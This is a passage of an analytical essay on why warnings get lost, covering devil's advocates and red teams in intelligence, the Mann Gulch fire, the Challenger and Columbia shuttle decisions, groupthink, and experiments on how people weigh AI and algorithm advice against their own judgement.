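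This is good evidence that most analysts do not simply ignore contrary items once they have recognised them. But the Dutch participants were told in advance whether each item was consistent with each hypothesis. The Army analysts and the readers of the *Iowa* case had to decide this for themselves, and their judgements were biased. The Dutch participants also had no earlier estimate to defend, unlike those who wrote the Israeli summary of 5 October 1973.

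### Devil's advocates and red teams

An analyst who uses a table is still in charge of the argument. The alternative is to have someone else argue against him. The best-known permanent example is the devil's advocate unit that Israeli Military Intelligence set up after 1973. The unit is often called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

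Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The unit criticises the analysts' work and argues for different conclusions in its own papers. It also examines sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Its members are experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and their papers go directly to the head of Military Intelligence and to the main decision-makers. Gedalia could not have held back a paper from this unit the way he held back Siman-Tov's memoranda. Kuperwasser says that ordinary analysts can also write papers explaining why they disagree.

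These arrangements make it easier for contrary arguments to reach senior readers, who must still decide how seriously to take them. If a unit's job is to object to every estimate, it will object whether the estimate is right or wrong, so only its arguments give readers a reason to change their minds. When an analyst who usually agrees with his colleagues signs a dissent, the dissent itself is some evidence that they are wrong.

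Experiments suggest that people respond differently to an assigned devil's advocate and a sincere dissenter. Charles Schwenk's review *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990) found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking than any form of devil's advocacy they tried.

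In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied how groups search for evidence. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. This favours Jervis's advice to choose someone who believes the unpopular case, though a commander may not have such a person on his staff. The groups also had no long-standing estimate to defend or general to satisfy, as a military staff might.

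In at least one case, a red team changed what a leader heard. In *Manhunt* (2012), the journalist Peter Bergen describes how a red team in 2011 reviewed the evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Its members' estimates went as low as 40%, while the CIA's lead analyst was at least 90% sure. President Obama heard the lower figures and ordered the raid anyway. Bin Laden was there, so the lower estimates were further from the truth, but a single outcome is not enough to judge whether 40% was a bad estimate.

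The Israeli review unit did not prevent the surprise in 2023, and Southern Command's red teams largely agreed with the view they had been set up to challenge. One disaster is not a fair test of a unit that has existed for half a century, but Israel has not published how often the unit's papers changed an estimate, or how often the change was an improvement. Both figures matter because a unit might change many estimates merely by making analysts more willing to issue warnings. An agency could collect these figures by recording analysts' probabilities before and after they read each opposing paper, and comparing both with what happened.

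## Organisational case studies: how groups and hierarchies lose a warning

Score tables and red teams can only help with a warning that has reached the people who use them. Many warnings never reach them, or arrive in a form that no longer looks alarming. Organisational researchers have traced such losses mainly through accidents, because accident inquiries question everyone involved and collect papers written before anyone knew the outcome. The most influential cases come from firefighting and the American space programme. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, the people in these cases had bosses, deadlines and colleagues.

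### Acting on a plausible story

In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argues that people usually act on a preconception first, then understand the situation by looking back at what their action produced. In his account, expectations guide which part of their experience people single out for closer attention. People then act on that part, and often change it in the direction they expected.

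The first step is close to ordinary confirmation bias, but the second changes the evidence. Suppose a staff's patrols have an 80% chance of detecting an enemy force in a sector in a given week. A silent week is then five times as likely if the sector is empty as if the enemy is there. If the staff moves three-quarters of the patrols elsewhere because the sector seems quiet, the chance of detection might fall to 20%, and a silent week would be only 1.25 times as likely if the sector is empty. Silent weeks will now be more common, and the staff should find them less reassuring. Israel's shift of intelligence resources away from Gaza before October 2023 may have had this effect.

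Weick's main example is the Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a toxic gas leak killed thousands of people in December 1984. Senior managers had decided the plant was unimportant, so they spent little on it. Maintenance got worse, skilled workers left, and the plant became as poor as the managers had assumed. Managers had also cut the operating staff from 12 to 6 per shift, although the plant relied on workers to notice leaks by the stinging in their eyes.

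Weick also thinks that people defend an assumption more firmly after they have acted on it in public and cannot undo the action. Bhopal's managers announced that they had corrected every safety violation listed in a 1982 report. Later they disconnected the chemical's refrigeration, which they considered a fairly safe way to save money. Weick concludes that anyone looking for an organisation's blind spots should find out what its members have publicly committed to.

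He writes that people's preconceptions are mostly weak and their actions usually novel enough to break the circle, so most people are not trapped in this way. He admits that his emphasis on human action may border on hyperbole, but defends it as a way to find more places where someone could intervene.

### Mann Gulch

On 5 August 1949, 15 smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in to remote fires, landed in Mann Gulch, Montana, where a ranger, Jim Harrison, was already at work. Within two hours the fire had caught them on a steep, grassy slope, and 13 of the 16 men died. Weick's *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993) made this one of the best-known cases in organisational research.

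The spotters on the aircraft had expected a "10:00 fire", the men's term for one the crew would control by ten the next morning. After landing, the crew ate supper. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with Harrison and came back worried that the thick forest near the landing place could become a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the men across the gulch and down towards the river while he and Harrison had a quick meal.

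Dodge rejoined the front of the line at about 5:40 p.m. and saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round and led them uphill. As the flames gained on them, he shouted to the men to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down on the ground it had burned. Nobody obeyed, but Dodge lay down in the ashes and lived. Two others, Robert Sallee and Walter Rumsey, escaped through a gap in the ridge.

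Weick argues that the men kept believing it was a 10:00 fire until it was too late, partly because of what they saw each other doing. The flames looked intense, but one man was taking photographs, and the foreman had stopped to eat. These signs of calm were poor evidence that the fire was minor, because the crew had partly produced them by acting as though it was, and each man may have been calm only because the others were. Each sign therefore added little to the others, as when three agents repeat what one informant told them.

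The crew's organisation also failed. Hellman normally walked at the back, repeating orders and checking that the men had understood them. With him in front, nobody did this, and the line stretched out. Only Dodge saw the fire cross the gulch, so the others did not know why he had turned them round. Weick thinks that by the time Dodge lit his fire, the men no longer saw themselves as a crew under a leader, and his order sounded mad.

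Much of this depends on guesses about what the men were thinking. Weick worked from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire* (1992). Maclean began collecting documents in 1976, long after Dodge had died, and interviewed Sallee and Rumsey almost three decades after the fire. In 1951 a member of the Forest Service's inquiry had persuaded both men to change their testimony about the timing. Weick considers Maclean's evidence strong because it combines interviews, records, objects found on the site and mathematical models of the fire. Those sources can help to establish where the men were and when, but they are much weaker evidence of why the 13 who died acted as they did. *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), a critic's blog post, questions whether Weick's reading of the events is right, given how heavily later theory and management advice depend on it.

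The men also had a fairly good reason to reject Dodge's last order. Firefighters learned to light escape fires only after Mann Gulch, so to the crew he seemed to be setting fire to their way out. The main fire was soon moving at about 610 feet a minute, and the two men who escaped unburned did so by running. The expectation of a 10:00 fire explains the unhurried hour before 5:40 better than it explains the last few minutes. Dodge had begun to doubt that expectation even during that hour, so the case is partly about a leader whose doubts did not reach his men.

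### How damage to the shuttle's seals became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The company Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings.

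The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, under the former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the problem back nine years.

| Date | What engineers learned | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure the joint opened, when it should have closed | Thiokol expected no significant trouble, but Marshall engineers wanted a redesign |
| November 1980 | The second ring might not seal once pressure had built up | NASA still classed the joint as having a backup |
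| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | New tests confirmed the doubts about the second ring | NASA classed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
| February to March 1984 | One flight had eroded rings in two joints | NASA accepted that some erosion would occur on later flights |
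| July 1985 | Gas had got past a first ring and eroded the second | Marshall imposed a restriction on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision rested on an engineering argument. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. But the original standard had allowed no erosion. Once managers had approved a flight with some damage, they could compare the next case with that flight instead of with the design.

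The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept an anomaly as normal because earlier instances did no harm. Her later chapter, *System Effects*, explains why the evidence did not look alarming. When a flight with damage was followed by flights with little or none, engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some of the worst incidents because the unusual circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so frequent that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so this one did not stand out.

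Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster. This was some evidence that the joints were safe, but weaker than it seemed. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 38%. If the risk was one in a thousand, it would be 98%, so the record favoured the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6.

NASA's leak test may have increased the damage. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to check for leaks, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure to make the test more reliable. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol came to suspect that the air was making holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. According to the commission's table, rings in the field joints (those assembled at the launch site) were damaged on one of the first eight flights whose boosters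 NASA recovered, and on six of the next fifteen. The engineers may therefore have produced some of the anomalies they were growing used to, much as Weick describes.

### The evening before the launch

Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing before *Challenger*'s launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah worried that cold would make the boosters' O-rings too stiff to seal in time. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the evening of 27 January, the engineers explained their concern by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

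Most of those involved described what followed to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, did not accept the reasoning. His colleague George Hardy was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued again for a delay and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

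Boisjoly struggled to show that cold was the cause. The flight at 53°F had far more soot behind its rings than any other, but someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. With only those two flights to compare, the link with temperature looked doubtful. The flights without damage were just as informative, and the commission's table includes them.

| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with heat damage in a field joint |
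|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four flights below 65°F would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250. That figure overstates the case, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data and all four cold flights came after the change in the leak test. But even among the 15 flights since that change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the eleven warm ones. The commission estimated the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints at 31°F. Nobody presented this comparison the night before the launch. The failure resembles the search errors in Wason's experiment more than a refusal to believe evidence.

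Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". This made the standard for delay almost impossible to meet. If losing the shuttle and its crew is a thousand times worse than a delay, a chance of disaster of about one in a thousand justifies waiting, but the engineers were trying to prove that the joint would fail. Commission member and physicist Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong, because five of *Challenger*'s joints held.

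The two senior NASA officials responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not hear of the dispute. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, had understood an earlier call that afternoon as a recommendation to delay, and suggested alerting Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the call had only raised some questions that needed answering, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

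### Why Vaughan rejects the story of rule-breaking

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the commission believed that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In the harshest version of this account, they gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan found instead, according to Psych Safety's summary of her book, that nobody broke any rules or took a risk they understood to be that serious.

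Her best evidence is that the same managers did stop flights for other reasons, such as a cracked fuel duct that posed an obvious threat. Schedule pressure therefore did not override every safety concern, though Vaughan thinks it discouraged a long investigation of a problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She also rejects the idea that middle managers hid the erosion, since everyone at the agency knew about it. More senior officials relied on the project's engineers to judge how serious it was, and the engineers had concluded that it was acceptable. Following every procedure made people more confident that they had done all they could.

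Some of the commission's evidence is less favourable to the managers. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the launch restriction or its six waivers. The written readiness reviews for *Challenger* did not mention the O-rings, although Mulloy insisted that everyone knew of them. NASA also handled the 1983 waiver outside its formal control board, though members of the board signed it. These omissions weaken the claim that the formal process worked as intended. They do not show that the managers expected a disaster, because someone who thinks erosion is harmless has little reason to mention it. Most likely, the managers sincerely misjudged the risk and were also less open about it than they should have been.

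### Whether the pattern recurred with *Columbia*

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said he doubted that it could have been the cause. "We were comfortable with it," he said.

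The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found few differences between the organisational causes of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. According to Vaughan, its report describes the same mixture of faint, conflicting and routine signals, which led NASA to treat foam strikes as normal. The Board also found that managers had given too little weight to engineers worried about the strike while *Columbia* was still in orbit. The *Columbia* case was worse in one respect, because managers had begun making some decisions through an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules.

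NASA made many changes after the Challenger accident in 1986, including moving or retiring the managers involved and setting up a headquarters safety office. But the individual centres' safety offices still depended on funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff again, and each successful flight made the cuts look reasonable. All 87 flights between the Challenger and Columbia accidents returned safely, so some of the changes may have worked, but NASA still came to treat another anomaly as normal.

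*Columbia* supports Vaughan's theory better than another old case would, because she published the theory seven years before the accident. But it is not a fully independent test, since Vaughan worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the board used her findings on *Challenger* for its comparison. People also chose the case because a shuttle was lost, so it cannot show how dangerous normalisation is. That would require following all the anomalies that NASA accepted, including the many that never hurt anyone.

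### Groupthink

Before Vaughan's book, the usual explanation of the *Challenger* decision was groupthink, according to Astronomy magazine. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), whose cases include Pearl Harbor and the American advance in Korea. He argued that members of a close-knit group may want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives.

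Janis expected groupthink in close groups when the members are also cut off from outside opinion, come from similar backgrounds, have a leader who pushes a favourite plan, and lack a fixed method for weighing options. Stress makes it more likely, especially after a recent failure or when nobody sees a better choice than the leader's. The signs include members who keep doubts to themselves, pressure on anyone who voices them, and a false impression that everybody agrees.

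Tests of Janis's groupthink theory have mostly supported its less distinctive parts. In a 1977 experiment, Matie Flowers found that groups considered fewer solutions when their leader pushed a view early, but that the groups' cohesion made no measurable difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) rated historical decisions, including many that Janis had used, and found that signs of groupthink were associated with faults in a group's structure and procedures, but not with cohesion or stress. These results suggest that commanders should hold back their opinions at first, but don't support the idea that close friendship among a staff is the problem.

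Janis's theory of groupthink also fits the *Challenger* teleconference badly. The participants worked for two organisations in several places, and the engineers objected openly and more than once. The Senate committee blamed groupthink for the Iraq estimate, but it was describing a presumption shared across whole agencies, whereas Janis's theory concerns small groups.

### Losing a warning when nobody reasons badly

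Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organisation's structure can hide a danger without anyone concealing it. NASA's readiness review had four levels. If a doubt about a part had an 80% chance of being passed on at each of the three handovers between them, it would reach the top only 51% of the time. Officials at the top who heard of no problem would then have fairly weak evidence that none existed, since they would not hear of a real problem almost half the time.

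Some warnings were lost because information was compartmentalised. Marshall's engineers objected to the design of the joint in memoranda of 1978 and 1979, and in the second they called Thiokol's position completely unacceptable, but Thiokol apparently never received either. In 1985 a group of engineers from both organisations tested the seals and grew increasingly worried, but it did not report to Aldrich's office. Similarly, Kimmel and Short did not receive most of the MAGIC messages in 1941.

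Summaries lost more of the warning. The 1980 description of the joint stated that nobody could verify the second ring under pressure, but a busy reader who saw only the classification would have concluded that there was a backup. Several documents kept the old classification long after NASA had changed it. An intelligence staff loses a warning in the same way when it reports "war improbable" to its superiors and leaves the grounds for doubt in an annex.

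People with doubts may also stop voicing them. Boisjoly told the commission that he accepted management's right to decide and saw no point in arguing further once he had had his say. That was a reasonable view of his job, but it meant the managers listening by telephone heard Thiokol's final recommendation without his objection. Mulloy did know of some opposition, because Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had kept arguing with him for a delay while the others conferred. An objection can disappear even when everyone behaves sensibly, if juniors stay silent because they think they have already lost and seniors take their silence for agreement.

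Divided responsibility was a problem in both accidents. Foam came from the fuel tank but damaged the orbiter, the part that carries the crew, and the NASA office meant to coordinate work across the shuttle's parts did not cover the orbiter. Safety staff usually heard about an anomaly only if engineers had already called it serious. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference of 27 January. Similarly, versions of Jericho Wall were not passed on during several changes of command.

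Bias can still play a part in these routes. Someone has to decide what goes into a summary, and an engineer who believes that erosion is harmless will leave it out. If four people in a row each tend to play down a problem slightly, the combined effect can be large.

### Remedies, and the objection that they come after the fact

From the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and called them high-reliability organisations. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute these organisations' safety record to five habits. Members treat small failures as signs of larger ones, resist simple explanations, keep watching the actual work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let whoever knows most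 decide, regardless of rank.

Several of these habits address faults in the cases above. Deference to expertise would have left the *Challenger* recommendation with Boisjoly and Thompson. For Mann Gulch, Weick suggests that each crew member should be able to imagine everyone's roles, so he can fill a gap or understand a strange order. The Columbia board wanted a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule, which would have given worried engineers somewhere to take their concerns. On a military staff, the equivalent would be an intelligence officer who can bypass his commander to send a dissent, as Israel's devil's advocates can.

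The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is weak. Researchers chose the organisations because they had good records, and seldom checked whether other organisations with the same habits had bad records. Someone choosing a reliable organisation at the end of 1985, weeks before the Challenger accident, might have picked the shuttle programme, which had detailed reviews and had brought its crews home safely from all 23 launches. Intelligence staffs also have less experience to learn from than aircraft carrier crews, who handle thousands of landings, because a staff may see only one surprise attack in a generation.

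Vaughan notes that every new office added in a reform makes an organisation more complicated and can create new places for information to get lost. After the loss of *Columbia*, NASA hired a consultancy to survey its culture, and only 40% of employees replied. The consultants then focused on teaching managers to listen and engineers to speak up, but did not change budgets, schedules or the distribution of power.

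A similar objection applies to the theories. Weick (2020) describes sensemaking as people creating order through small actions and then treating that order as a justification. Almost any decision fits that description, good or bad. Weick also wrote in 1988 that firm justifications can help in a crisis by giving people something to act on, but a theory that allows for both good and bad results needs to specify in advance when each will occur. Normalisation of deviance has the same difficulty, because when engineers accept an anomaly and nothing happens, people call it learning from experience.

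### Where bias and organisation predict different things

NASA replaced the managers who were in charge when Challenger was lost in 1986, but a similar failure preceded the loss of Columbia in 2003. If particular people had been the problem, replacing them should have helped. This counts against explanations from temperament, such as Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski's account of Israel's intelligence failure in 1973, at least as general explanations. A bias that everyone shares could still explain both failures, since the new managers would have had it too.

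Giving a decision-maker the complete file would be a better test. An official who sees everything should change his mind if warnings fail because they get lost on the way, but will mostly explain the evidence away if he is biased. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA's senior officials would have launched *Challenger* if they had known all the facts, but nobody can check that. Mulloy had most of the facts and still argued against the engineers' recommendation. Better distribution of the facts might therefore have helped Moore and Aldrich, but probably not Mulloy.

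Lund's reversal is hard to explain by confirmation bias alone. He had just presented a recommendation to a large audience, so both that bias and Weick's account of commitment would lead us to expect him to defend it. Yet he abandoned it within about half an hour, on much the same evidence, after an important customer objected and his superior asked him to think as a manager. Boisjoly had accepted the erosion for years under normal conditions, so he too had an earlier judgement to protect, but he argued hardest for delay. Each man's responsibilities that night seem to explain his behaviour better than his earlier beliefs do.

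The two explanations also differ over what changes as evidence accumulates. In Rabin and Schrag's model, a biased person misreads the signals. Shuttle engineers measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch and mostly recorded it correctly, but the amount they would accept kept rising. To tell which happened in an intelligence staff, an investigator could compare the descriptions of the enemy's preparations in its files with the level it had said would cause alarm. If the descriptions are accurate but that level rises after each quiet month, teaching analysts to read reports more fairly will not help much. The staff would need to fix the level in advance and require someone outside the branch to approve any change.

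## Experiments on people and programs that judge machine outputs

Modern staffs receive some reports from programs, such as software that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs. A program has no rank, and overruling one offends nobody. If staffs dismiss warnings mainly because of who sent them, we would expect them to treat a program's warning differently from a lieutenant's, whereas if confirmation bias is the main cause, we would expect them to explain away both.

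Researchers have studied this tendency in people and programs that judge what a machine has produced or done. Hardly any experiments involved warnings of attack, and most participants were members of the public.

### What each bias predicts

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output too readily and neglecting evidence against it. It includes doing nothing because the machine gave no alarm. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. Confirmation bias means favouring what one already believes, whether a machine or a person contradicts it. If an analyst decides that a photograph shows lorries and then dismisses a program's different answer, the cause could be confirmation bias, algorithm aversion or both.

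| | Program also answers "lorries" | Program answers "tanks" and is right | Program answers "tanks" and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts it without another look | Switches, correctly | Switches, wrongly |
| Algorithm aversion | Gains too little confidence | Keeps his view, wrongly | Keeps his view, correctly |
| Confirmation bias | Gains too much confidence | Keeps his view, wrongly | Keeps his view, correctly |

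Algorithm aversion and confirmation bias look the same when a program's advice contradicts what analysts expect, so an experimenter also has to test how they respond when it matches. The experimenter can also separate the two by giving some analysts the same advice from a human. Analysts with algorithm aversion will reject the program's advice more often than the human's, while those with confirmation bias will reject both equally often.

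It is sensible for an analyst to switch to the program's answer if the program is more accurate than he is, so switching is not in itself a sign of automation bias. Confirmation bias can also have the same effect as automation bias, because an evaluator who starts out believing that the program is nearly always right will hold on to that belief and defer to the program.

### Early studies

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. A staff that treats its sources this way will soon reject good ones, since even good sources raise false alarms.

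Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whoever had given it, as confirmation bias would predict. The effect did not appear among 1,345 civil servants, but a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm shortly before the test may have made them unusually careful.

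In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions about X-rays. On average, the predictions did not make them more accurate. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image. A doctor who makes both mistakes will learn too little when the AI disagrees and may be too reassured when it agrees.

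### When an AI contradicts a diagnosis

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026, *What's the Difference?*) gave 81 people, mostly under 35, short descriptions of patients' symptoms. For each patient, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation with a brief explanation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's choice and half contradicted it.

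| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their diagnosis | 320 trials | 176 trials |
| Switched | 4 trials | 148 trials |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

People therefore kept their view slightly more often than they gave it up. Those who kept it lost 0.36 points of confidence on average, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain the switching, but argue that confirmation bias must also have been involved, because agreement raised confidence much more than disagreement lowered it.

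Even an unbiased person would show some of that imbalance. Suppose she gives her own diagnosis a 50% chance and two others 25% each, and the AI gives the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI gives the same diagnosis as hers, her confidence should rise to 82%. If it gives a different one, she should switch to that diagnosis with 61% confidence, up from the 50% she had in her own. So a small rise in confidence after switching is not a sign of bias.

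The people who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed provide better evidence. Someone who starts out 80% confident should rise to 95% if the same AI agrees and fall to 59% if it disagrees, so disagreement should lower her confidence more than agreement would raise it. Yet the confidence of those who kept their diagnosis fell by little more than a third of the average gain from agreement. This fits confirmation bias, but the comparison is rough because a seven-point confidence rating is not a probability. These participants may also have been the ones who trusted the AI least.

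The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the voice mattered. Participants found a human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy than a flat, mechanical one, but the voice did not measurably change how they responded to the advice. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment cannot show whether people were wrong to switch.

### Confident accusations of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly whether a person was wrong to reject a machine's judgement. Its 373 participants each judged ten written accounts of events such as car accidents, half of which contained lies. With each account they saw the verdict of an imaginary lie-detecting AI, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and they gave their own verdict on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of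 the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

On average, participants moved the AI's verdict 19 points towards true when it had classified an account as a lie, but only 5 points towards a lie when it had classified the account as true. The higher the AI's confidence that an account was a lie, the further participants' own answers were from its verdict.

This distance would grow even if people gave the AI the same weight every time. Suppose a reader starts at +10 because she thinks every account is probably true, and always settles halfway between her opinion and the AI's. Her answer would be 7.5 points from an AI verdict of −5, 27.5 points from −45, but only 17.5 points from +45. The results may therefore reflect a steady expectation of honesty more than a special dislike of confident machines.

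Participants still made poor use of the accurate AI. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by how often a judge would rate a random true account as more truthful than a random lie, so guessing would score 50% and a perfect judge 100%. The accurate AI alone scored 90%, but people who saw its verdicts scored 76%. People with the inaccurate AI scored 57%, against 54% for the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, a program was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

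Participants who thought they were better than the AI tended to deviate more from its verdicts. The researchers also point out that people normally assume others are honest, and that falsely accusing someone has social consequences. Both reasons have parallels in intelligence warning, since attacks, like lies, are fairly rare, and an officer who wrongly predicts one faces consequences. But in the experiment lies were as common as true accounts, so the assumption of honesty that works in daily life misled participants.

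### Research that made people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether checking an AI's answers helps people catch its mistakes in subjects where they have less expertise than the AI. They used OpenAI language models from 2023, which are much weaker than current ones, and questions about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language.

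In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, then discussed them with the AI and answered again. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its answer was right on three of the four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards. They would have reached 75% by always accepting the AI's answer.

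A person who knows only that an AI is right three times in four should multiply the odds of its answer by 3, the answer's likelihood ratio. Participants multiplied the odds by about 3.8 on average, by 4.5 when the AI was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but still moved towards the wrong ones.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. They moved less towards its preferred answer and did better on the questions it got wrong, although the researchers had not planned the second comparison. Their overall accuracy showed no statistically significant improvement. Reading both sets of arguments resembles the remedy of considering the opposite.

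The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions from the AI to guide their research.

After their research, participants had more confidence in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. The guidance did not help, as participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 74% of the time. Both groups would again have scored 75% by always agreeing with the AI. The later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the problem.

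Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. In one Lojban question, the two possible translations differed in a single word, but the AI's explanation also covered the words they shared. Confirming the shared words probably felt like progress, though it could not show which translation was right. This evidence had a likelihood ratio of 1, like the troops at the border in the ACH example.

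Bias may not account for all of the rise in confidence. A question that misleads an AI may also mislead someone who searches the internet without seeing the AI's answer. Ten other people did the same work with no AI and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to determine how much of the error came from the questions.

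Scores also varied less with AI. Individual scores typically differed from the average by 4 to 6 percentage points with it and by about 12 without it. People who read the same answer tended to get similar results, so asking several of them would add less than asking several people who had worked without AI. A staff that gives every analyst the same program's output before they write their estimates may lose some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful.

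### Effort, attitude and earlier mistakes

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each participant saw ten, and the analysis used the last seven, four of which were wrong.

Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Overall they were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. If a staff required analysts to justify in writing every objection to a program's output, it would probably discourage both good and bad objections. Whether that helps depends on whether accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

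Many participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But most of the suggestions were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. For example, if a sceptic rejects 70% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones, while a more trusting person rejects 60% and 20%, then when four suggestions in seven are wrong, the sceptic would judge 70% of them correctly and the trusting person 69%. If one in twenty were wrong, the sceptic would still judge 70% correctly, but the trusting person would judge 79% correctly.

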